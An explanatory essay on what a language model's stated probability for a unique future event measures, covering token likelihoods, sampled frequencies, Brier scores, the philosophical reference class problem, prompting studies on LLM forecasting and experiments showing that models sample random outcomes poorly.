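# What a language model's stated probability for a unique future event measures

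## One forecasting question and three ways to read a model's probability

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. Such models power assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to forecast events, such as whether a bill will pass or a ceasefire will hold until spring, and they often reply with a percentage. Some proposals for controlling AI systems would use such a percentage to decide whether an action goes ahead, so it matters what it measures.

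There are three ways to get a probability out of a model, and they can give different answers to the same question. A user can ask the model for a number, which is its *stated probability*. Someone with access to the model's output probabilities can look up the probability of the answer "Yes", which is the *token likelihood*. Or the user can ask the question many times and count the runs that end in "Yes", which gives the *sampled frequency*. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate all three with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 runs, a researcher who counts runs will credit it with about 95% confidence in Fincher. If it names Fincher in 40, Quentin Tarantino in 25 and Sofia Coppola in 35, the figure drops to about 40%. Researchers commonly treat all three as measurements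 of the model's *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, though it is disputed whether models have credences at all.

### From a prompt to a text

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It starts from the user's text, the prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the fragment "So long and thanks for". In a toy vocabulary of four words, Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

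$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, the four words get probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

That list is the next-token distribution, and it is the network's only output. To produce text, a program draws one token at random from the distribution ("all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, and so on), adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. The network returns a new distribution, in which "the" now has probability 0.77, and the program draws again. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to a different text on every run.

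Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the program draws a token. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 leaves all four words near 0.25. As the temperature approaches 0, the program picks the most likely token every time.

In the first stage of training, software runs the network over enormous amounts of text and adjusts it to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training, called a *base model*, therefore estimates how often a text like the one so far continues with a given token, which makes the 0.44 a number about text. Later stages, called *post-training*, turn the base model into an assistant by rewarding whole answers, after which this description no longer strictly holds.

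### The government question

Suppose someone asks a model whether the government of a named country will fall before 1 July 2027. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Reading | What the user does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Asks once for a number | 70% |
| Stated probability, averaged | Asks 100 times for a number | Average 66%, with scatter |
| Token likelihood | Asks for one word and reads the next-token distribution | "Yes" 0.85, "No" 0.10 (0.895 for "Yes" after rescaling) |
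| Sampled frequency | Lets the model reason before it answers, 100 times | "Yes" in 92 runs |

Forecasting studies mostly collect the number the model writes, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) notes. For example, the prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists the possible outcomes of an event and requires a rationale of two or three sentences, followed by a number between 0 and 1 for each outcome.

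But the model generates the number as it does any other text. It drew "70" from a distribution that also contained "65" and "60", which is why the answers to a hundred requests scatter around 66%. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) objects that a written confidence keeps the digit and discards the probability the model gave to that digit. If the token "70" had a likelihood of 0.4, that would be the chance of the model writing "70", not the chance of the government falling. The digit likelihoods are still useful for finding the average stated number without a hundred runs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this by starting the number with "0." and weighting each possible next digit by its likelihood, with a 7 counting as 0.75, the midpoint of its range.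 If a model splits its probability evenly between 6 and 7, the average is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.70.

The probability a model states also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, questions from a prediction market among Google employees. The model gave consistently higher probabilities when the prompt asked for a rationale first than when it asked for the number alone.

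The token likelihood has a different weakness. In the invented example, "Yes" and "No" leave 0.05 for all other tokens. Dividing 0.85 by 0.95 gives 0.895, but this is right only if the remaining 0.05 would split between yes and no in the same ratio. If all of it were on "Probably", 0.90 would be a fairer figure for yes, and if it were on "Unlikely", 0.85 would be. Longer answers make this worse, because several phrases can share one meaning. In a clinical example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, one prompt yields 0.45 for "urgent review" and 0.15 for "immediate escalation", while a rewording with the same information yields 0.20 and 0.40. The rewording changes which of the two phrases is more likely, but their combined probability stays at 0.60. Dixon treats the phrase's likelihood and the printed number as separate measurements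 and does not assume they are equal.

Outsiders often cannot read token likelihoods. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities (the usual form in which companies report token likelihoods), a custom temperature, or a reasoning effort of "none". Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that the company's Python library dropped its temperature setting in August. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can still take all three readings. Counting runs requires only the answers, and *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) relies on it for that reason.

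### Where the readings meet and where they part

The sampled frequency and the token likelihood are related by simple arithmetic. Call the prompt *q* and a possible reasoning text *r*. The model produces *r* with probability P(r|q), the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and then answers "Yes" with probability P(Yes|q,r). Adding up over every reasoning text it could produce gives

$$P(\text{Yes}\mid q) = \sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(\text{Yes}\mid q, r)$$

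Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible texts, but sampling can estimate it. Each run draws one *r* with probability P(r|q) and then draws an answer, so a run ends in "Yes" with probability P(Yes|q). The share of "Yes" in *n* independent runs therefore estimates P(Yes|q), with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where *p* is P(Yes|q). With the observed 0.92 for *p* and 100 for *n*, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/100) ≈ 0.027, so P(Yes|q) probably lies between 87% and 97%. Ten thousand runs would cut the standard error to about a quarter of a percentage point, but they would add no information about the government.

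The 92% can come from averaging over different reasoning texts. Suppose 90% of them argue that the coalition will break, after which "Yes" has a likelihood of 0.99, and the other 10% argue that it will hold, after which "Yes" has a likelihood of 0.29. The average is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.92. Most of the uncertainty is in which argument the model writes, and the token likelihood at the end of a single run would be either 0.99 or 0.29 rather than 0.92.

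Without reasoning, the sum has only one term. If the answer must be a single token and the temperature is 1, the program draws "Yes" with probability 0.85. A hundred runs will give about 85 "Yes" answers, and with more runs the sampled frequency converges on the token likelihood, because both measure the same probability. Excluding runs that answer neither "Yes" nor "No" raises the share to 0.895. The 92% came from a different prompt, which allowed reasoning, so it need not match, although with only 100 runs the gap between 92% and 89.5% is within the noise.

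The temperature has to be 1 for this. A temperature of τ raises the odds of "Yes" against "No", here 8.5 to 1, to the power 1/τ, so any other value changes them. At a temperature of 0.5, "Yes" would be the answer in 98.6% of the runs that give either answer, and at 2 it would be the answer in 74.5%. At about 2.5 the share would be 70%, which would match the stated probability only because of the temperature chosen.

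A model's stated 70% need not agree with the other readings, even at temperature 1. Consider a human forecaster who believes that the government has a 70% chance of falling but may answer only "Yes" or "No". The forecaster should say "Yes" every time, even if asked a hundred times, because "Yes" is more likely to be right. The forecaster then has a credence of 70% and a sampled frequency of 100%, without any inconsistency. Saying "Yes" on a random 70% of occasions would make the two numbers match, but the answer would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, against 70% for always saying "Yes". Training that rewards correct short answers similarly pushes a model towards concentrating its probability on the more likely word. Next-token prediction also doesn't require the probability of "Yes" after one prompt to match the percentage the model writes after another.

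### How to score a forecast

Given many forecasts and their outcomes, one can at least check the forecasts as a group. A forecaster has good *calibration* if about 70% of the events it gave a 70% probability happen, about 20% of those it gave 20% happen, and so on. *Expected calibration error* summarizes how far the forecasts are from this. With the forecasts grouped into bins, it is the average gap between each bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. If 60 of 100 events forecast at 70% happen, and 45 of 50 forecast at 90% happen, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the error is 100/150 × 0.10 ≈ 0.067.

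Good calibration is easy to achieve, though. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 40% chance gets a perfect calibration score of 0, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

The *Brier score* is harder to satisfy that way. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

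$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. The Brier score, where lower is better, separates them. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.30 and 0.90. The forecaster who always writes 40% scores 0.24, and anyone who can also tell likely events from unlikely ones will do better.

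The Brier score can still make a forecaster look better than it is when most outcomes go the same way. In their experiment with PaLM 2, Pratt and colleagues found that the plainest prompt scored better than the human market, 0.122 against 0.133 (lower is better). But most of the events had not happened, and the model's probabilities were generally low. When the researchers gave equal weight to the events that happened and those that did not, the market scored better, 0.175 against 0.196.

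The Brier score also rewards honesty, in a precise sense. Suppose a forecaster's credence in the event is *p* and the number it writes is *f*. By its own lights, it expects a score of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$$
$$= (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on *f*, so the expected score is lowest when *f* equals *p*. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. With a credence of 0.7, a forecaster expects a score of 0.21 from writing 70% and 0.25 from writing 90%. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. The same forecaster expects 0.42 from writing 70% and only 0.30 from writing 100%, so that rule rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic loss from the first stage of a model's training is proper, which is why a base model's token probabilities tend towards the frequencies in its training text.

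### One outcome for three numbers

The algebra works whatever *p* means, and philosophers disagree about what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the main accounts. On the frequency account, a probability is the share of cases in a *reference class* that have the outcome, such as the share of comparable governments that fell. Choosing the reference class is a notorious problem. On the propensity account, a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and some versions allow such a tendency for a single occasion. On the degree-of-belief account, a probability is an agent's credence, which one classic analysis equates with the price at which the agent would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.

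The three readings match these accounts awkwardly. The sampled frequency is a frequency, but of program runs. The token likelihood is close to a textbook propensity, the tendency of a sampling set-up to output "Yes" on a single draw. Only the stated 70% appears to be about the government, but it is a few characters of text, and the claim that it expresses anyone's credence needs separate support.

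The outcome can't show which number was right either, because all three allow for both results. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* assumes that every event has a true probability, but people can observe only whether the event happened, recorded as 1 or 0. If the government falls, the squared errors are 0.09 for the stated 70%, 0.011 for the rescaled token likelihood and 0.006 for the sampled frequency, so the highest probability has the smallest error. If it survives, the errors are 0.49, 0.80 and 0.85, and the lowest probability has the smallest error.

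The outcome gives some evidence about which figure was right. The government is 1.3 times as likely to fall if the right figure was 92% than if it was 70%, and 3.75 times as likely to survive if the right figure was 70% than if it was 92%. Twenty independent events of the same sort would let us tell 70% from 92% about nine times in ten. But this government faces this deadline only once, so someone would have to decide which other events are of the same sort.

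## John Smith's death: which group gives a single event its probability

In *The Logic of Chance* (1876), the English logician John Venn described the problem of deciding which events are "of the same sort", using a forecast of how long one man would live. The blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces the passage. If eight out of ten men aged 50 live another eleven years, then John Smith, who is 50, seems to have an 80% chance of reaching 61 and a 20% chance of dying first. Venn then considered the reverse problem, in which we start with only John Smith and have to find the right group for him.

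Smith belongs to many groups. Elsewhere Venn describes him as consumptive, meaning that he has tuberculosis, and this example also assumes that he lives in a seaside town. In these invented records, every group consists of men aged 50.

| Group | Men | Died before 61 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Consumptives | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Residents of the town | 500 | 50 | 10% |

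Smith is in all three groups, and all three rows can be correct at once. The reference class problem is how to choose which group to use when someone wants a single probability for Smith.

### Von Mises and Reichenbach

The mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed the strictest version of the frequency account in the early twentieth century, denied that Smith has a probability of dying at all. For von Mises, a probability is the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless sequence of cases. If $f_N$ is the share of deaths among the first $N$ men, the probability of death is

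$$p = \lim_{N\to\infty} f_N$$

Von Mises also required that the limit stay the same in any subsequence chosen without looking at the outcomes, such as every third man. A large population of men aged 50 can approximate such a sequence, but Smith alone can't, because the share of deaths in a group of one is either 0 or 1. Removing one man from an endless sequence also leaves its limit unchanged. The 20% therefore describes the sequence, and von Mises considered "Smith's probability of death" a meaningless phrase.

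This is enough for an insurer with 10,000 policies, who needs to know that about 2,000 will pay out but not which ones. It doesn't help Smith decide whether to buy a pension. It would also mean that the question of how likely a particular government is to fall by July has no right answer, even in principle.

Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, wanted people to be able to act on single cases, so he let them apply a class's frequency to one of its members as a working assumption. His rule was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The consumptives are a narrower class than all men of 50, and there are 200 of them on record, so on this rule Smith's figure is 70%. That seems right, because a doctor who quoted 20% to a consumptive would be ignoring the most important fact about him.

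But a narrower class also has less data. With 200 consumptives, the standard error of the 70% is about 3 percentage points. If only four men on record share Smith's illness, trade and family history, and three of them died, the figure is 75% with a standard error of about 22 points. The frequency might approach a limit as the description gets more detailed. In *On Individual Risk* (2018), the statistician Philip Dawid calls this hypothetical limit the "deep" risk, but he sees no clear reason to expect it and little evidence for it. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the group matching the description shrinks until only the individual is left.

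The rule fails altogether when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with the consumptives and the townspeople. Suppose ten men on record belong to both groups, but the hospital's register leaves out addresses and the town's register leaves out diseases. Nobody then knows how many of the ten died, and the two known rates hardly limit the possibilities:

| Deaths among the ten men in both groups | Deaths among other consumptives | Deaths among other townspeople |
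|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 139 of 190 | 49 of 490 |
| 9 of 10 | 131 of 190 | 41 of 490 |

Either row adds up to 140 deaths among 200 consumptives and 50 among 500 townspeople. If sea air cured consumption, the row with one death would be more plausible. If the town had a sanatorium for hopeless cases, the row with nine deaths would be. The rate for men like Smith could even fall outside the range of 10% to 70%.

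In Venn's own version, a doctor must decide whether to send a consumptive Englishman to live in Madeira. Living there harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten consumptives. Venn thought that nobody could decide without more data. Reichenbach agreed that no inference is possible in such a case, and said the only remedy is to collect statistics on people who belong to both classes. That works if there are enough such people and the decision can wait.

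*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) includes this kind of overlap in its definition of the problem. One of its examples is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten spectators are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he sneaked in without paying is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian.

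The counts in this example are enough to show that Alfred paid. If he had not, the nine scouts and the two Canadians who did pay would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. The puzzle would work as intended if there were eleven payers. Finding the answer requires combining all the counts rather than choosing a single class.

### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects people who think of probability as a propensity or a degree of belief, as well as frequentists. He first separated a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of Smith's death *is*, given that different classes yield different values. The epistemological problem is which value someone should use.

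Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem goes away if we treat all probabilities as conditional. A man of 50 has a 70% probability of dying given that he is consumptive and a 10% probability given that he lives in the town. These don't contradict each other, any more than a place's distances from two cities do. But the epistemological problem remains, because Smith's doctor still has to know which condition to use.

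If the propensity account attaches a propensity to a repeatable set-up, someone has to decide which of Smith's features are part of the set-up, which again means choosing a class. If it attaches the propensity to the complete state of the world at a given moment, there is only one value, but nobody could find out what it is. Dawid similarly complains that there is little guidance on how to assess a propensity except by looking at frequencies in a group.

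Degrees of belief, or credences, must obey the rules of probability, but those rules allow a credence of 3% in Smith's death as readily as one of 97%, as long as the credences in his death and survival add up to 100%. Hájek calls such permissive accounts "no-theory" theories. They avoid the reference class problem but leave it unclear why anyone should act on the number. If we also require credences to match known frequencies, we have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes much the same point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors read probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan objects that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should go into the credence, and that calling it a credence does not help with this.

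Can the believer do better by using all the evidence at once, instead of picking a class? Take the odds of death from the records. They are 1 to 4 for all men, 7 to 3 for consumptives and 1 to 9 for townspeople. Consumption multiplies the odds by about 9.3, and living in the town multiplies them by about 0.44. Someone who believes that illness and residence are independent, both among the men who die and among those who survive, can apply both factors:

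$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 9.33 \times 0.444 \approx 1.04$$

This corresponds to a probability of 51%, which is not the frequency of any group on record, so the believer doesn't have to choose between 10% and 70%. However, someone who suspects a sanatorium will reject the independence assumption and get a higher figure from the same records. The result depends on an opinion about how the two factors combine, which the records don't show.

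Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the degree-of-belief account, connected beliefs to frequencies in a more principled way. Suppose a person regards a series of cases as *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the person's probabilities. De Finetti proved that this person must be certain that the frequency will approach some limit and, on learning that limit, must adopt it as the probability of each single case. Men who differ can still be exchangeable if the person has no information that distinguishes them, so the class depends on what the person knows.

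But what we know about an event can place it in more than one class. In Dawid's example, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. He fails 10% of his other exams, and 60% of the other students fail statistics. His risk of failing is 10% to someone who can't tell the exams apart and 60% to someone who can't tell the students apart. Anyone who knows both figures should combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam. This can be done mathematically in principle, but Dawid calls it highly non-trivial.

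Even if Karl could resit the same exam indefinitely, his results might not form the right reference class, because each failure might lower his confidence and each pass restore it. Dawid compares this to an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The long-run share of red is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and it depends heavily on the first few draws. Before the first draw, though, the sensible probability of red is one half. Similarly, a government that survives one crisis may be stronger or weaker in the next.

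Hájek's "no-theory" charge is therefore too harsh on a believer who has reasons for treating some cases as alike. But two believers with different reasons will still assign different probabilities to Smith's death, and they can't determine from the records which one to use.

### Starting from the individual forecasts

All of these attempts start with a group and try to reach the individual. Dawid also considers the opposite direction. A forecaster gives a probability $p_k$ for each case $k$, by whatever method, and we then compare these numbers with the outcomes $e_k$, recorded as 1 or 0. At the least, the averages should agree over a long run:

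$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k$$

As with calibration, a forecaster can pass by always stating the overall rate. But if it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% would fail on the odd days alone, because it rains on all of them or none. Dawid therefore requires the average forecast to match the observed frequency on every subset of days that can be selected using information available to the forecaster, such as all Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

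That is a severe demand. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass all of these tests, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the sequence goes on. The frequencies therefore come close to determining the individual probabilities, without anyone having to choose a reference class.

But they do so only in the limit. One could change the forecasts for any finite number of people without affecting the long-run averages, so Smith's figure could still be anything. No forecasting method is guaranteed in advance to pass all the tests, either. The forecasts also depend on the information used. If one forecaster uses only past rainfall and another also uses temperature and wind, the second's forecasts will vary across the days when the first says 40%, but they will average 40% if both forecasters pass their tests.

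Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. To assess the risk that a particular prisoner will commit a violent act after release, he would use everything he knows to work out the odds at which he would bet, and invite others to judge him on his forecasting record. He adds that using less information, such as a few simple characteristics fixed by law, can be wise because it is easier to get the frequencies right for a few broad groups than for many small ones.

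Two forecasters with good records can still disagree about Smith. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows how they can reduce their disagreement if it extends to many people. Suppose that for 1,000 of the 10,000 men, model A predicts a 60% risk of death and model B predicts 30%. These 1,000 men form a new reference class, defined by the disagreement, that is large enough to check the predictions against outcomes. If 350 of them died, A was wrong by 25 points on average. Lowering A's predictions for these men to 35% reduces its mean squared error by 0.25², or 0.0625, within the group and by 0.00625 over all 10,000 men. The forecasters then look for another large group on which the models disagree, and repeat. Because every correction reduces the error of at least one model by a minimum amount, and errors can't fall below zero, the process ends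 after a limited number of rounds, when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

The models may agree on something false. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose at random, before the beginning of time, the days on which it would certainly rain. The weather records would look the same in both worlds, so reconciling the models would not reveal which one we live in. The procedure also leaves some people out. Even if the models end up within one point of each other for 99% of people, someone called Kasey may be in the remaining 1%. Roth and colleagues admit they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving people like Kasey the benefit of the doubt, which is practical because there are few of them.

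Roth and Tolbert conclude that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem, even though a hospital model that assigns a readmission risk to thousands of patients requires a choice of class for each one. When two models disagree about thousands of patients, those patients' outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, whereas a disagreement about Alfred alone leaves only one outcome to check.

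The government with its one deadline is in Alfred's position. A forecaster could group the question about it with a thousand others in politics, but the guarantee assumes that past and future cases are random draws from the same population. That assumption is reasonable for hospital patients from one year to the next, but much less reasonable for governments, which are few, influence one another and change over time.

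Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a problem. Höltgen holds that a probability is always the output of a prediction method, which consists of an abstraction (a simplified description of the case) and a predictor that turns the description into a number. A look-up table for consumptives of 50 is one method and a weather simulation is another. Höltgen argues against Hájek that even the full description "consumptive Englishman aged 50" does not fix a probability, because different mortality tables give different figures. On this view there is no true number to find, and we should choose a method that gets the frequencies right on the sets of cases we care about.

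Höltgen illustrates this with an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and being caught in the rain without one causes 3. If the probability of rain is $p$, the expected annoyance is $1-p$ with the umbrella and $3p$ without it, so carrying it is better when $p$ is above 25%. If the forecasts are well calibrated, someone who follows this rule will correctly predict their total annoyance over the year, and no other threshold would have given a lower total, whether or not any single day had a "real" chance of rain.

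This works well for umbrellas, where the same decision comes up every day. For a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, Höltgen concedes that the set is too small to expect the frequencies to come out right. A good record is still some reason to trust the number, though possibly a weak one, and more caution is sensible. I think a problem remains. Smith's doctor no longer has to ask which class Smith really belongs to, but still has to decide whether the method should be right about the consumptives, the townspeople or some other set of patients.

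### The class behind a stated probability

An actuary who quotes 20% can show the table it came from, but a language model's 70% chance that a government will fall comes with no stated reference class. The number could reflect how often that country's governments fall within a year, how often coalitions survive the loss of a partner, or no such frequency at all.

People have the same difficulty with numbers they hear every day. Dawid describes a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Some thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of 100 clouds were black. Meteorologists normally mean that it rains the next day in three out of ten cases when the weather is like today's.

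One can ask a language model to use a reference class. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether this improves forecasts. They gave 100 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B), all trained on data from before the answers were known. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts changed or added something. One asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" Another told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and adjust it to the case at hand. A third asked for several reference classes, a probability for each, and an average weighted by how informative each class was. For comparison, the table includes a prompt for explicit Bayesian reasoning, which told the model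 to start with a prior probability and update it on each piece of information.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| 100 similar cases | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Several reference classes | 44.3% | 13.9 points | −0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

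The four models' Brier scores averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, so an improvement of 0.014 is modest. It may also be due to chance. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, none of the three prompts about similar cases had a statistically significant effect, while the Bayesian prompt made forecasts significantly worse. A simpler analysis found significant gains for "100 similar cases" and "base rate first", but it wrongly treated the four models' answers to the same question as independent.

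The main analysis probably slightly understates the evidence that the "100 similar cases" instruction had an effect. The effect has a z-value of −2.56, which corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.01, or about 0.13 after correcting for 37 comparisons. Schoenegger and colleagues report 0.77, apparently because they applied the correction twice. Even 0.13 is weak evidence, though. In a second experiment, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, a prompt that combined the base-rate and 100-cases instructions changed the Brier score by only −0.004, which was again not significant. The average forecast with this prompt was 38.4%, lower than with either instruction alone in the first experiment.

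The wording could have changed the class behind the forecast, because a model that first writes "about 30 in 100 similar governments fell" computes its final number from a text that includes this sentence. But the prompts let the model decide what counts as similar, and the accuracy scores cover only the final forecast, so they don't show whether the class changed or only the number. One of the questions was whether an airport in France would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December, and past Decembers are an obvious class for it. Another was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024, and it is hard to say what 99 similar cases would be.

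The prompts' wording could also have changed the forecasts without the model using any reference class. Both base-rate prompts lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points, which, as with PaLM 2, can improve the score if most of the events don't happen. But this drop can't easily explain the whole gain. Lowering every control forecast by 2.6 points would improve the Brier score by 0.014 only if about 17% of the events happened. The prompts also moved forecasts further from 50%, so they did more than lower all the forecasts by the same amount.

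"Out of 100 similar cases" may be just another way of writing a percentage. Dawid mentions a graphic that shows a risk as a set of possible futures, with some coloured red, and notes that it can help people understand a probability even when the probability came from somewhere else. A model that already tends to write 30% can write "30 out of 100" without counting any cases.

A better test would vary the class by giving a model Smith's full description with only the hospital's statistics, then only the town's, and then both. If the model's number comes from the class, it should be near 70% with the hospital's figures and near 10% with the town's. With both, the prompt that asks for a weighted average would always give a number between 10% and 70%, even if nine of the ten consumptives in the town had died.

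## Coin flips: the chance a model states and the chance with which it answers

Coins and dice have known probabilities, unlike the government question, where nobody knows the right probability or even whether there is one. An experimenter can therefore use coins and dice to check separately whether a model understands a probability and whether its own answers occur with that probability.

### Recognising flips and producing them

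Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, ran both checks with simulated coins that land 1 or 0. They first tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could recognise a coin from its flips. A Python program simulated 100 flips of each of eleven coins, whose chances of landing 1 ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The researchers paired every set of flips with each of the eleven chances and asked the model whether the two matched, so the right answer was yes for 11 of the 121 pairs. The model reliably rejected the wrong pairs and made only minor errors on the right ones. Those errors are understandable, because a fair coin can give 48 ones in 100 flips.

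Next, the model had to produce the flips itself, one per request. Each request included the chance of a 1, a prompt for one sample and a reminder that the model had no random number generator. When the researchers put these flips through the same recognition test, the model matched them to the requested chance far less often, except at 0% and 100%. The flips contained too many ones, and the model could recognise this, often taking them for flips of a coin with a higher chance of a 1 than requested.

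The researchers also asked for 100 flips at each of 101 chances of a 1. With the original prompt, Llama's share of ones differed from the requested chance by 25 percentage points on average. A program that ignored the prompt and always flipped a fair coin would also be off by about 25 points, as would one that always wrote the more likely digit. A perfect sampler would be off by about 3 points by chance. When the prompt stated the chances of both digits, rather than only the chance of a 1, Llama's error fell to 12 points, but the wording that worked best for Llama was not the best for DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-2.5. Averaged over four wordings, each of the four models in the study (these three and GPT-4.1-nano) was off by 20 or 21 points. Longer reasoning before the answer did not reliably reduce the error.

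A method that the researchers call verbalized rejection sampling did help. A program flips a fair coin, and the model decides whether to keep the result. If the target is a 30% chance of a 1, the model should keep every 0 and keep a 1 with probability 3/7. Kept ones are then 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.214 of all flips and kept zeros are 0.5, so ones make up 0.214/0.714, or 30%, of the kept flips. The model is still bad at keeping ones at the right rate, but it doesn't have to randomize for zeros. If it keeps 53% of the ones instead of 43%, their final share rises only to about 35%. The method cut Llama's average error from 20 points to 6.

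In one variant, stating the chance correctly did not bring the model's answers closer to it. The program always proposed a 1, so all the randomness had to come from the model. In its written reasoning, the model usually miscalculated the probability of keeping the 1, and its actual rate was off by 12 points on average. When the researchers instructed it to do the calculation properly, it did, but the average error in its actual rate rose to 18 points.

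### One draw per request

Two larger studies from 2026 found the same gap in other models. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. Each model produced 1,000 draws from each distribution in a single response and another 1,000 in separate requests. A set of draws passed if a statistical test at the 1% level found no significant difference from the target distribution, so a perfect sampler would pass about 99% of the time. In a single response, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions and the best passed on six. In separate requests, ten of the eleven models passed on none, and the other passed on one.

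That one success was a coin with a 70% chance of a 1. Five of the other models missed the target for this coin by the same amount, 0.32, which almost certainly means that each of them wrote 1 a thousand times in a row. Doing so would miss 0.70 by 0.30, but Zhao and colleagues measured the distance from a computer-generated sample, which would itself have differed slightly from 70%. Always writing 1 would have been the best strategy for predicting the flip, as with the forecaster who always answers "Yes", but Zhao and colleagues asked the models for a random number.

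When models made all their draws in a single response, none missed the 70% by more than 0.16. In that setup, the earlier draws are in the model's context and it can correct for them, which it can't do when each draw is a separate request.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, also used separate requests, mainly with Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3. When they asked for a uniform draw from the digits 0 to 9, the results were so uneven that a uniform sampler would practically never produce them, and no temperature setting fixed this. The order of the options also affected the model's choices. Asked to choose uniformly from "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favoured "up". When the list began "up, down, left, right", it favoured "left" and "right", even though the prompt still gave each option a one-in-five chance.

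Gu and colleagues also measured the probability that two models and their base versions assigned to each of the ten digit tokens with reasoning switched off. A correct sampler would assign each digit 10%.

| Model | Likeliest digit | Least likely digit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69.4% | 0.02% |
| OLMo3-7B, base | 13.6% | 5.7% |

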